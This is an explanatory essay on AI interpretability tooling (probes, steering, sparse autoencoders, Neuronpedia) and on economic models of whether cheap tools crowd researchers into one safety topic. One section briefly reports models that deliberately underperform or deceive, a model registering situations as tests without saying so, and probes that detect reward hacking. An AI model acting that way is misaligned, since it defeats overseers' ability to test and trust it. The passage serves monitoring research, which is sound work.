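# Open Tools, Cheap Experiments and the Crowding of Topics in AI Safety Research

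## Interpretability, steering and what it means for a topic to be crowded

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Its topics include testing how models behave, training methods, ways of supervising models in use, and rules for the companies that build them. Interpretability, another of these topics, explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations, whereas most testing examines only inputs and outputs. Between 2022 and 2026, free software and downloadable models made many interpretability experiments much cheaper to run. It is an open question whether this drew newcomers to the topic regardless of how much their work was likely to improve safety. Answering it requires some familiarity with the experiments and a careful account of what "too many researchers" could mean.

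### Three operations on activations

A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) studies a small model with 26 layers and 1,152 numbers per token at each layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such lists as "opaque to a human reader". Someone who uses a model through a chat website never sees them. With an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, a researcher can record the activations and also overwrite them while the model runs.

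The lists are usable because each one marks a point in a space with many dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. The further a point lies along a direction, the more strongly that concept is present. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) discuss this idea as the linear representation hypothesis in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers. They find good support for the claim that some concepts are represented this way, but the claim that all concepts are is false for at least some models.

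One example is refusal, when a chat model declines a request. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated a direction for refusal from only 64 prompts, 32 that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. They recorded the model's activations just before it began its reply, averaged them for each set of prompts, and subtracted one average from the other.

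Suppose, as an invented example, that each activation has two numbers instead of thousands, and that the average is (3, 1) before a refusal and (1, 1) before an ordinary answer. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0), and shrinking that to length one gives a refusal direction r = (1, 0).

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a labelled property. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Training normally sets the weights, but this example uses r instead. A request with activation (2.6, 0.4) scores 2.6, which is above the halfway mark of 2, so the probe predicts a refusal. A request for a soup recipe, with activation (1.2, 0.7), scores 1.2, so the probe doesn't flag it. Because probes find correlations, a probe can work well on a direction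 that the model itself doesn't use. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers treat probe results as hypotheses.

**Steering** tests such a hypothesis by intervening. The experimenter picks a direction v and a strength α, and while the model is running replaces h with

h' = h + αv.

Without any retraining, setting v = r and α = 2 moves the soup request from (1.2, 0.7) to (3.2, 0.7), well past the threshold. Steering can also make real models refuse harmless requests. Joad and colleagues assembled 200 test prompts, half of which called for refusal, and balanced them so that the unsteered model refused exactly 50% of each half. When they steered Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, along a safety-related refusal direction, it refused all 200 prompts, so its share of correct responses stayed at 50%.

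Both of these operations need someone to choose the concept beforehand. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) does not. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. One half of it, the encoder, computes

f = ReLU(Wh + b),

where W and b are learned numbers and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. The other half rebuilds the activation as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, plus a constant. Each direction d in the list is a *feature*, and the matching entry of f gives the amount of it present. In training their SAEs, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, minimised the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty for every feature in use, which is what keeps the sum short. (They also swapped ReLU for a variant with a learned threshold.) The list itself is long. Chopra used SAEs with between 16,384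 and 262,144 features for activations of 1,152 numbers.

In the two-number case, suppose the list holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the rows of W are the same three directions, and every entry of b is −0.5. The activation (2.6, 0.4) then gives 2.1, −0.1 and −0.9 before ReLU, and 2.1, 0 and 0 after it, so the rebuilt activation is (2.1, 0). A single feature accounts for most of the original activation, with some error.

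The training does not label features, so researchers name each one by looking at the texts that activate it, in the hope that it matches one human concept. To find refusal features, Joad and colleagues searched a published SAE for those that were active much more often before refusals than before ordinary answers. They averaged the directions of the top ten and steered the model with that average. This again increased refusals, while features picked at random had much weaker effects.

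The operations differ considerably in the resources they need. A few dozen labelled prompts can be enough for a probe or a steering direction. Lieberum and colleagues write that SAEs "can be highly expensive and difficult to train", so it matters when a laboratory publishes a set of trained SAEs (a *released dictionary*) for anyone to download. The resources needed may fall further. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested a model's individual neurons, which need neither a dictionary nor labelled examples. The neurons steered about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled data.

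### Why safety researchers want them

Tests of behaviour can miss a model that deliberately underperforms or deceives its users. Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to monitor activations directly. Before the release of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its activations into text and found signs that it was registering some situations as tests without mentioning this in its output. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes fast enough for real-time detection of reward hacking, where a model earns its reward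 by cheating at the task. Researchers also hope to use steering to correct a model's behaviour without retraining it.

These are reasons to think that somebody should do the work. How many people should do it is a separate matter.

### Entry cost, feedback time and promise

*Entry cost* is the time, skill, computing and money that a newcomer needs to get a first result on a topic. It can be quite low. Chopra, an independent researcher, studied what changes inside a model during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a task. The study used an open model with one billion parameters, at most 2,000 training examples per task, and ready-made descriptions of features from a *feature browser*, a website that shows what each feature responds to. It also used a released dictionary, so Chopra did not have to train any SAEs.

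*Feedback time* is the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result. Neel Nanda, who wrote the free library TransformerLens, made short feedback time its central design goal. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, he counts "extremely short feedback loops" among the pleasures of the field and wants the library to make the wait for a result so brief that research feels like play. In one demonstration, a few lines of code switch off one component in the first layer of a small model, and the model's prediction error on a sentence rises from 4.00 to 5.45. Nanda also wants the library to make the field easier to enter for people outside industry. But a field can be easy to enter and still have long feedback times. Anyone can start writing about AI policy for almost nothing and then wait years to learn whether a proposal worked.

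*Promise* is the safety value that one can expect from one more researcher on a topic. The words "one more" matter, and Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, shows why. Kitcher, a philosopher of science, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and have two methods to choose from. Each method has a return function, the chance that it succeeds if n people use it. One version is

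P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the chance of success with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. Early workers add a lot and late ones very little.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05 for both methods, and p is 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the worse. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the methods cannot both succeed, so their chances add up. If everyone follows the better method, the community's chance of success is about 60%. The best division puts 57 chemists on the better method and 43 on the worse, which raises the chance to 83%. With 80 on the better method and 20 on the worse, the chance is 78%, and one more chemist would add only a tenth as much on the better method as on the worse, so even the best available method can have too many people working on it.

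A research topic is *crowded* when it has more researchers than its promise relative to other topics justifies. The chemists at 80 to 20 are crowded in the same sense, with methods in place of topics.

Cheap tools complicate the comparison because they attract people to a method and also change its curve. Suppose a new instrument doubles k for the better method only. Every chemist who uses that method now achieves more, but the best number of chemists using it falls from 57 to 43, because a smaller group can achieve most of what the method allows. With other starting numbers, the best number rises. The size of an influx after a tool's release therefore doesn't show whether the influx is a sensible response to better prospects or an overshoot.

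Researchers cannot measure a topic's promise directly either, so they judge it, and they disagree. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven co-authors, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to choose problems by two criteria. The first is whether solving a problem bears directly on whether the arrival of highly capable AI goes well, and the second is whether the team is better placed than others to solve it. A more modest check is to compare a method with a *baseline*, a simpler method that it must beat to show that it adds something. Failure does not prove that the topic lacks promise, since a young method may improve, but repeated failure should lower the estimate.

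### The claim, and what would count against it

A topic that doubles in size may still not be crowded if it was badly short of people before. Crowding can also happen without growth, when a topic's methods disappoint or researchers solve its main problems.

It also matters whether the extra people would otherwise have worked outside safety research (*entry*) or on other safety topics (*diversion*). Suppose interpretability grows from 50 researchers to 100. If the other topics keep their 200, safety research has gained 50 people, and even if the last of them add little, the loss is mostly mentors' and reviewers' time. If the other topics fall to 150, the field has gained nobody, and the whole effect depends on whether those 50 contributed more in their old topics. Kitcher's calculations allow only for diversion because they hold the workforce fixed, an assumption Kitcher concedes is "surely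 unreasonable". Diversion can be invisible because nobody has to leave a job for it to happen. A student who was going to join safety research anyway, and would have worked on behavioural tests if the interpretability tools had been less convenient, also counts as diverted.

This section examines the claim that making a topic easier to enter draws more researchers to it than its promise justifies. The claim may be wrong about the cause, since funding, fashion, good mentors and a sincere belief in the topic could each produce the same influx. It may also be wrong about the excess, if easier entry did draw the researchers but the topic could use them.

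Sharkey and colleagues criticize "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers chose tasks to study inside models because those tasks were simple to define and study. They say the resulting successes gave a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be. If researchers choose problems within a topic for their ease, there is reason to take seriously the idea that they choose topics the same way, but testing that idea requires other kinds of evidence.

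The claim that new tools draw researchers to a topic would be stronger if work on the topic increased after its tools appeared, and increased most on models with released dictionaries, while topics of similar standing without new tools stayed flat. It would also be stronger if newcomers mentioned convenience more readily than importance. But this evidence would only help explain why people came. To show that too many came, one would also need signs that additional work on the topic has low promise, such as popular methods losing to baselines while researchers keep arriving, or experienced researchers judging that the next recruit would do more good elsewhere. To show that other topics lost researchers as a result, one would need to find people who would otherwise have worked on them.

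The claim would be weaker if growth began before the tools appeared, or if topics where experiments did not become cheaper grew just as fast. It would also be weaker if researchers left promptly once tests of a method went badly, because people who leave a topic because of the evidence were probably not there for convenience alone. If most newcomers would otherwise have stayed out of safety research, the claim could still be true, but much of the reason to worry about it would be gone.

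## What became cheap, and by how much

If new tools drew people into interpretability, the field should have grown after the tools appeared. Checking this requires dates and a rough idea of how much each tool saved. The work became easier roughly in the order a newcomer would do it, starting with the code.

### Code for reaching the activations

Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to try independent research. Nanda writes in the library's README that there was good free software for running and training models, but very little for examining their internals. Anthropic's staff already had a tool for this, called Garcon. Its interface inspired the core of TransformerLens, which gave people outside the company a similar tool.

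The library works through *hooks*. A hook is a short function that a researcher attaches to a named point in the model, such as the output of layer 6. When the computation reaches that point, the library passes the activations to the hook before the next layer receives them. The hook can copy the activations for the researcher to read, or edit them by returning different numbers, which the model uses for the rest of the computation. Steering needs only a hook that replaces the activation h with h + αv.

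A January 2023 tutorial by a researcher who posts as StefanHex walks through a complete experiment on GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI. Given a text that introduces Alex Hart and later mentions Alex again, the model predicts Hart as the next word. StefanHex first runs the model on the same text with the surname Carroll and saves its activations. StefanHex then runs it on the Hart text, using a hook to replace the 768 numbers at the surname's position after layer 6 with the saved ones. The model now predicts Carroll, so those numbers carried the surname. Repeating the swap at every layer and position maps where the information travels. StefanHex says readers can get up to speed in one weekend with a free account on Google Colab, a service that runs code on Google's machines.

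So people content with small models could already start cheaply in early 2023, before anyone had released a large dictionary. They also got fast feedback, as Nanda had intended.

TransformerLens's early documentation used GPT-2 as its example of a model to load. The library has since grown to support more than 9,000 models in over 50 architecture families, according to its current README. That is about 180 models per family, so most must be variations on shared designs. The count also overstates how much easier the work became, because StefanHex wrote in 2023 that the library already supported most of the relevant open models.

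Interpretability libraries shorten code less than one might expect, because PyTorch, the general library most researchers use to build neural networks, already has hooks. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) shows the same edit written in plain PyTorch and with NNsight, the paper's own library. The edit sets three neurons in the middle of an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to a high value, which makes the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie". It takes six lines in PyTorch and three with NNsight. An experienced programmer gains little from writing three fewer lines. A beginner probably gains more from the material that accompanies the libraries. The TransformerLens README links to tutorials with exercises and solutions and to a list of 200 open problems, so a newcomer could get a first research problem from the same page as the software. Nanda writes there that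 "the bar for entry is low".

Running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), spread over many devices, before any experiment begins. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues therefore built NDIF, a service that keeps large open models loaded on shared machines. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop and adds the instruction `remote=True`. NNsight records the requested reads and edits as a graph and sends it to NDIF, which runs them on the loaded model and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. Many people use the same copy of the model, so nobody has to load or store it alone.

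Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, although much stronger open models were available. The team suspects that engineering and infrastructure were part of the reason. But small models also return results faster, and Nanda had been telling newcomers that a small model in a Colab notebook was enough for many important problems. The figure therefore doesn't show how much computing had held researchers back, since they may have preferred small models for their convenience.

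The corresponding library for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is SAELens, which took over this work when the maintainers of TransformerLens removed their own SAE code. Several other libraries exist, and training a small SAE with one of them no longer takes much expertise. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used the default settings of a library called sparsify to train SAEs for two small Qwen3 models, which are open models from Alibaba. The researchers chose the layers but did no other tuning for these models, which left only the computation needed for training.

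### Dictionaries that someone else had trained

Training an SAE is awkward because of the volume of data. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, a token of text takes up 2 bytes, but its activation at one place in the model takes up about 8,000. Storing the activations from that one place therefore takes about 4,000 times as much space as storing the text, and a full dictionary needs activations from every layer.

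In 2024, Google DeepMind trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for its Gemma 2 models and released them as Gemma Scope, which anyone can download for free. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in how many features can be active at once. To make them, Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations and used more than a fifth as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

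He and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, reduced the hardware needed by generating activations in small batches, training on them and then discarding them. With this method, a single A100, a common data-centre GPU, is enough to train SAEs on a model with 8 billion parameters. However, training a second SAE of a different size at the same place requires generating the same activations again. Their 256 SAEs cover four places in each of the model's 32 layers, at two sizes. By October 2024, a university group with one good GPU could train its own SAEs for a mid-sized model, and the release saved other groups from repeating that work.

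In December 2025 Google DeepMind followed with a larger suite for Gemma 3. Making it involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, according to the release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025). The suite covers the plain and chat versions of all five model sizes, ten models in total. Each layer has SAEs at three places, in two sizes and at two levels of sparsity. The 1B chat model that Chopra studied has 26 layers, so it has 26 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 312 SAEs, plus extra ones for selected layers. For the chat versions, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues started from the plain models' SAEs and adjusted them on conversations, which produces a usable SAE sooner than training from scratch (*Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, 2025).

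The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), released in May, contains SAEs for every layer of seven Alibaba models. They cover 544 combinations of layer and setting.

| Release | Date | Models covered | Number of SAEs | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | over 2,000 | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope, He and colleagues | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 32,000 or 128,000 |
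| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | December 2025 | ten Gemma 3 models, 270M to 27B | 312 or more for the 1B chat model alone | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen Team | May 2026 | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 544 | 32,000 to 128,000 |

Released SAEs still cover only some models. Qwen-Scope, for example, includes neither of the two Qwen3 sizes for which researchers trained their own SAEs in January. A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a suite of SAEs, trained on public text, for the chat versions of Qwen3, including one of those sizes, 4B. A newcomer who wants to avoid training SAEs must therefore choose a model that already has them.

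Releasing a tool does not mean its makers think the topic is the best use of a newcomer's time. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had already made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, but hoped the suite would still be useful to others. By the end of 2025, SAEs were easier to use than ever, but one of the teams that knew them best was putting less effort into them.

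### A website in place of code

Neuronpedia is the best-known feature browser. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, set it up in the summer of 2023 as a reference work for the individual neurons of GPT-2. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, recounts how it grew into a game in which players wrote explanations of what a neuron responds to. They submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of these scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game addressed only one narrow research question. In early 2024, on the advice of Joseph Bloom, who worked on SAELens, Lin closed it and rebuilt the site around SAEs.

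Each feature now has its own page with the texts that activate it most, a short machine-written description, and a box where visitors can test their own sentences. Visitors can also steer a model from the browser. In March 2025 Lin released the site's code and more than four terabytes of data on 11 models, so that research groups could run private copies. In 2026 Neuronpedia's home page lists 40 models and offers a search over more than 50 million features and other directions.

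By then the site also offered tools beyond SAEs. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia added natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, in May 2026; a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in June; and the Jacobian lens, another of Anthropic's methods for reading activations, in July. Some of the posts also include open questions for readers to work on. In a May post that included a working demonstration, Neuronpedia reported that natural language autoencoders can sometimes label SAE features and asked for a volunteer to write up why.

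*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) made it easy to run a much harder experiment, tracing how features interact inside a model. A single feature rarely explains a behaviour, since models combine many features over several layers. Researchers at Anthropic had developed a way to trace which features activate which later ones and draw the result as a graph, but outsiders needed several tools that worked poorly together. *circuit-tracer* combined the tracing, drawing and testing in one free library. It works on models of up to 14 billion parameters, where earlier open code stopped at 2 billion, and needs only one prompt instead of a specially built dataset.

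Hanna and colleagues tried the library on a two-step question, the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Gemma 2 2B gave Austin a probability of 44%, and the graph contained features for Texas between Dallas and the answer. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and strengthened the matching California features tenfold. Sacramento became the most likely answer at 30%, and Austin fell to 9%. The experiment reproduced on an open model a result that Anthropic had first obtained on its own model. A newcomer can repeat it on Colab's free GPU, or on Neuronpedia without writing any code. The library depends on *transcoders*, which are related to SAEs and predict a component's output from its input. One of the sets it uses comes from Gemma Scope, which made the library easier to build.

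### One feature, before and after

Suppose that a newcomer wants to find a feature for scam emails in a Gemma model and to see whether amplifying it makes the model more suspicious. (A feature of this kind exists: Google DeepMind's announcement displays one that responds to phrases such as "Nigerian Prince".)

Without a released dictionary, a researcher studying Gemma 2 9B would proceed as follows. The figures are those Lieberum and colleagues report for their own training.

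1. Run the model over eight billion tokens of text and save its activations at one place in one layer. This fills about 100 tebibytes of disk, or some 110,000 gigabytes.
2. Train an SAE with about 131,000 features. Training takes in 4,096 activations at a time, so there are about 1.95 million steps, and at 45 milliseconds each they last 24 hours on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. If one chip rents for $2 an hour (an assumed round figure), that is about $390 per attempt, and finding a good level of sparsity usually takes several. The disks and the first step cost extra.
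3. Find the feature. Run a set of scam emails and a set of ordinary emails through the model and the SAE, average every feature over each set, and rank the features by the difference. Then read the texts that activate the top few, since none of them has a label yet.
4. Write a hook that adds the feature's direction to the activations, and compare the model's replies with and without it.

Someone who already knew how to do all this might need a week. A newcomer would first have to learn how to train an SAE, which could take far longer. The approach of He and colleagues needs only one GPU and none of the disks, but the researcher still has to understand the training and carry it out.

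With Gemma Scope 2, a download replaces the first two steps. The newcomer opens a Colab notebook and loads Gemma 3 1B with one of its SAEs. For steering, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends an SAE with 262,000 features and medium sparsity, from one of four selected layers. Such an SAE has about 600 million parameters, more than half as many as the model. At four bytes each, they take up 2.4 gigabytes, which fits easily into the 15 gigabytes of memory on Colab's free GPU. The third and fourth steps are the same as before, except that the newcomer can look up the top features on Neuronpedia instead of collecting example texts. Someone who can program a little could probably do all of this in an afternoon, for free.

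A newcomer can search Neuronpedia for "scam emails", open a likely feature, paste in a few real emails to see whether the feature activates, and then set a strength on the steering page. This takes minutes and requires no programming, only a computer with a browser.

The Qwen team ran into this kind of problem when a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its reply to an English prompt. The team ranked the SAE's features by how strongly the faulty reply activated them and found one for Chinese text near the top. When the team suppressed this feature during generation, the model replied entirely in English.

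The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the new tools, though, because almost the whole saving is in training the SAE, which the newcomer did not strictly need. Someone who already knows which concept to look for can steer with a difference of two averages, as Joad and colleagues did for refusal. That method was always cheap, and McDougall and colleagues still describe full SAE suites as costly next to steering vectors and probes. The dictionaries brought an expensive method down to about the price of methods that were already cheap. They matter most to someone who wants to search a model without knowing what is there.

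The first result takes minutes, but finding out whether the scam feature does anything useful takes longer. The newcomer has to try many emails, steer with random features for comparison, and check whether a plain instruction in the prompt works just as well. None of the releases did this testing, and it is easy to skip when a website returns a striking reply at once.

### What stayed expensive

Developers keep the weights of the most capable models secret, so outsiders cannot read or edit the activations, whatever software they have. Newcomers work on weaker models and have to hope that the results carry over to stronger ones.

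Very large open models are available in principle, but studying them takes serious engineering. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company needed only one night to run the usual interpretability methods on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Its engineers had to modify the model's serving software to collect activations too. Some of this engineering is now available to everyone through the software that runs Neuronpedia, whose release in August 2026 is described in *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026). For large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of the usual library, although in a side-by-side demonstration one complete task finished only about seven times faster. Anyone using the software outside the Neuronpedia website still has to rent the GPUs.

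A new model also needs a new dictionary, and dictionaries that span several layers are getting harder to train. McDougall and colleagues explain that, with a naive method, the computing needed to train them grows with the square of the number of layers. They reduced this to roughly proportional growth by using specialised code and splitting each dictionary across many devices. They trained dictionaries that cover a whole model only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

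Downloads do not remove the expense of training. A researcher who wants to compare ways of training a safer model has to train the models, and an SAE made for the original may fit them badly. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on a reasoning task and compared its internals before and after. In a late layer, the activations still pointed in almost the same direction (a similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical), but the similarity of the SAE's feature values had dropped to 0.56. Chopra reads this drop as a sign of real change inside the model, but it is also consistent with earlier findings, which Chopra cites, that SAEs reconstruct activations less reliably after fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore use released SAEs to study training, but the results are harder to interpret than those from the original model.

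Finally, people still have to interpret the output. Hanna and colleagues call the labelling and grouping of features in their graphs "highly manual", and they know of no method for combining graphs from many prompts into one account of how a model does a task.

### Coding agents and the topics without special tools

The savings described so far all favoured one topic, but the spread of coding agents affects any topic whose experiments consist of code. These agents are AI systems that write, run and correct programs on request. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for describing a program in plain language and accepting whatever the model writes. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, describe the same habit spreading to research, where a person supplies the question and judges the results while agents search the literature,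 write the code, run the experiments and draft the text.

The AI Scientist, an early system for fully automated research, produced complete machine-learning papers for under $15 each. Agent Laboratory, which starts from a person's idea, cut the cost of research by 84%, according to its developers. They also found that many of the AI Scientist's experiments failed because of coding errors. Both are early systems, and agents program much better now. None of the figures comes from safety research specifically, so they support the claim that experiments became cheaper in general but don't show by how much on any given topic.

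This could shrink the advantage of interpretability. In an invented example, an interpretability experiment takes two hours to program with existing libraries and one hour to run. An experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a strong one has no such libraries, so it takes 40 hours to program and one hour to run. If an agent does nine-tenths of the programming, the totals fall from 3 and 41 hours to 1.2 and 5. Interpretability is still faster, but by about four hours instead of 38, so a student who cares at all about which topic matters more has much less reason to choose by convenience.

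The gap may close less than this suggests, because agents also benefit from good libraries. When Lin opened Neuronpedia's code in 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needed only one prompt to build a new steering app from its parts. Lin expects people to use interp-engine through their agents as well, by adding a few words to their prompts. Chopra used a small OpenAI model for a different task, sorting features into seven categories such as safety and reasoning. Agents save coding time but don't shorten other delays, such as long training runs, and checking their results can take longer than before. Feng and Liu list the difficulty of verifying an agent's work among the main limits of doing research with agents, and they expect a flood of polished but mediocre papers.

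Agents also make it harder to measure the effect of the earlier tools, which relies on comparing interpretability with topics that lacked cheap tools. That comparison was never perfect, since anyone could test a model's behaviour through a commercial interface at little cost throughout the period. It gets steadily worse from 2025 onwards, because almost every topic that runs on code became cheaper at once. The effect is easier to measure from 2022 to 2024, when the new libraries and dictionaries mostly served interpretability.

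## Economic models: when does a lower entry cost misdirect researchers?

If tools cut a week's work to an afternoon, some newcomers will probably choose different topics. It is less clear that this leaves the field worse off, as a small model with invented numbers illustrates.

### A hundred newcomers and two topics

Suppose 100 newcomers each choose between topic A, which is about to get good tools, and topic B, which is not. If n of them choose A, their work is worth 10√n in total, and the work of the others on B is worth 20√(100 − n). The square roots give each topic diminishing returns, since four times as many people produce only twice as much value.

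Each newcomer receives the average value of work on the chosen topic, as credit or a job for example, and pays that topic's entry cost. People switch until neither topic is the better deal. With equal entry costs this happens where

10/√n = 20/√(100 − n),

which puts 20 people on A and 80 on B. Their work is worth 10√20 + 20√80 = 223.6, and no other split produces more.

Now suppose tools cut A's entry cost by 1, in the same units as value. The condition becomes

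10/√n + 1 = 20/√(100 − n),

and the newcomers split about 40 to 60. Their research is now worth 218.2, a loss of 2.4%. One more person would add about 0.79 on A and 1.29 on B, so A is crowded. The tools doubled the number of people on A without making their research any more valuable.

But the total of 218.2 excludes the effort that the tools saved. Forty people each saved one unit. If they put that effort to equally good use elsewhere, society gains 40 and the total is 258.2. If nobody had moved, only 20 people would have saved effort, and the total would have been 243.6. By this measure the newcomers were right to move, and more people should have joined them, since the total is highest when about 62 people work with the tools and 38 work without them.

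| | People on A and B | Value of research | Value including saved effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal entry costs | 20 and 80 | 223.6 | 223.6 |
| A cheaper, nobody moves | 20 and 80 | 223.6 | 243.6 |
| A cheaper, free choice | 40 and 60 | 218.2 | 258.2 |
| A cheaper, best split if saved effort counts | 62 and 38 | 202.0 | 264.0 |

Too few people move because each person receives the average return, not what they add. At a 40 to 60 split, someone on B receives 2.58 but adds only 1.29, and the rest comes out of what others on B would have received. If that person moves to A, the community loses 1.29 in research on B, gains 0.79 on A and saves 1 in effort, for a net gain of 0.5, but the person who moved is no better off.

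Whether the move to A was a mistake therefore depends on how researchers use the effort they saved. In this example, the move is worthwhile, and the tools have not misdirected anyone, if a little over a quarter of that effort goes into something useful, such as further experiments.

Easier entry could save less effort than it appears to. Some of the work may only have shifted to other people, such as mentors and reviewers who now deal with more beginners. A slow start may also have taught newcomers things they needed later, so skipping it would save less than it seems to. And if topic A attracts people because it offers a quick publication, they may not be saving any effort.

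### New people and diverted people

The model has so far held the number of newcomers at 100, so everyone who joined A left B. Suppose instead that the tools bring 30 extra people to A who would otherwise have done no safety research, and that the original 100 stay where they were. The split is then 50 to 80 and the research is worth 249.6, up from 223.6. (A now pays slightly better than B, so about six people would leave B if they could, but that lowers the total only to 246.9.)

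Topic A is still crowded in this case, because one more person would add 0.71 there, compared with 1.12 on topic B. The total would have been 255.0 if the 30 had spread themselves optimally across the topics, but that was not possible because they came for the tools.

Moving 20 people from B to A reduced total research by 5.4, and eight new people on A are enough to make up for that. The first few moves reduce research very little because the original split was the best one, where a person adds the same amount on either topic. So for total research to fall, diversion must far exceed entry in this example, or the topics must already have been out of balance.

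The 30 entrants could have been doing something else. Together they add 26.0, or an average of 0.87 each. If their work outside safety research would have been worth more than that to society, their entry was also a loss.

Evidence from medicine suggests that established researchers are hard to divert. *Innovation* (Bryan and Williams, 2021), a survey of the economics of innovation, cites an estimate that it took millions of dollars in additional funding to get one applicant to the US National Institutes of Health to take up a project only slightly different from their earlier work. A free software library is unlikely to move many such people. Students who have not yet specialised have much less to give up, so most diversion probably happens among them.

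### When free choice already sends too many

With equal costs, the newcomers found the best split without guidance only because both topics had square-root curves. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) examines what happens with other curves. In its basic model, a fixed number of researchers choose among many problems with the same entry cost, and those who choose a problem share its expected value equally. The researchers also receive the full social value of what they discover, which rules out the usual bad incentives.

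Free choice then gives the best result only if a 1% increase in researchers raises the chance of success by the same percentage on every problem, however many people already work on it. If the chance of success grows with the square root of the number of researchers, that percentage is always about 0.5%. But a chance of success cannot rise above 1, so on any real problem the percentage must eventually fall towards zero as more researchers join. In the standard model of a research race it falls from the start, and too many people end up on what Hopenhayn and Squintani call "hot" lines of research, those with the highest expected return per researcher. A line can be hot because its problems are easy or cheap, even if they are not especially valuable.

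In Kitcher's example of 100 chemists, the chance of success is highest, at 83%, when 57 work on the better method. If the chemists on each method share its expected credit equally, 72 choose the better one and the chance falls to 81%. With the new instrument, the best number drops to 43, which would give an 87% chance of success, but 73 chemists choose the better method when free to do so, and the chance is 82%. The instrument attracts only one more chemist, but the excess grows from 15 people to 30. Faster tools can therefore make a topic crowded with almost no influx, and counting newcomers would not reveal the crowding.

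The losses in these examples are a few per cent. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's basic model, the loss is largest, at about 20%, when a few problems are worth far more than the rest. They find much larger losses when researchers who finish one problem can move to another, because everyone then rushes to the good problems and leaves the poor ones for later.

Their smallest example has two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. One person working alone solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two together with probability 1/2. In a single round, the expected value is 1.5 whether they work together on the better problem or take one each. Over two rounds, taking one each is slightly better, at 2.55 against 2.5, because the better problem is more likely to remain for both to work on in the second round. But a researcher expects 1.25 from joining a colleague on the better problem and only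 0.90 from taking the other, so both choose the better one. This loss depends on problems keeping their value while they wait. A safety problem that must be solved before some more capable system arrives may not, in which case there is less harm in both researchers choosing the better problem first.

### Credit that follows papers

This assumes that people are rewarded in line with the value of their work. Suppose instead that credit depends on the number of papers, and that work on A yields twice as many papers per unit of value as work on B. Each person on A then receives 20/√n instead of 10/√n, and the 100 newcomers split evenly between A and B. Their research is worth 212.1 in total, so more value is lost than when the entry cost fell. Entry costs are unchanged here, so no saved effort offsets the loss.

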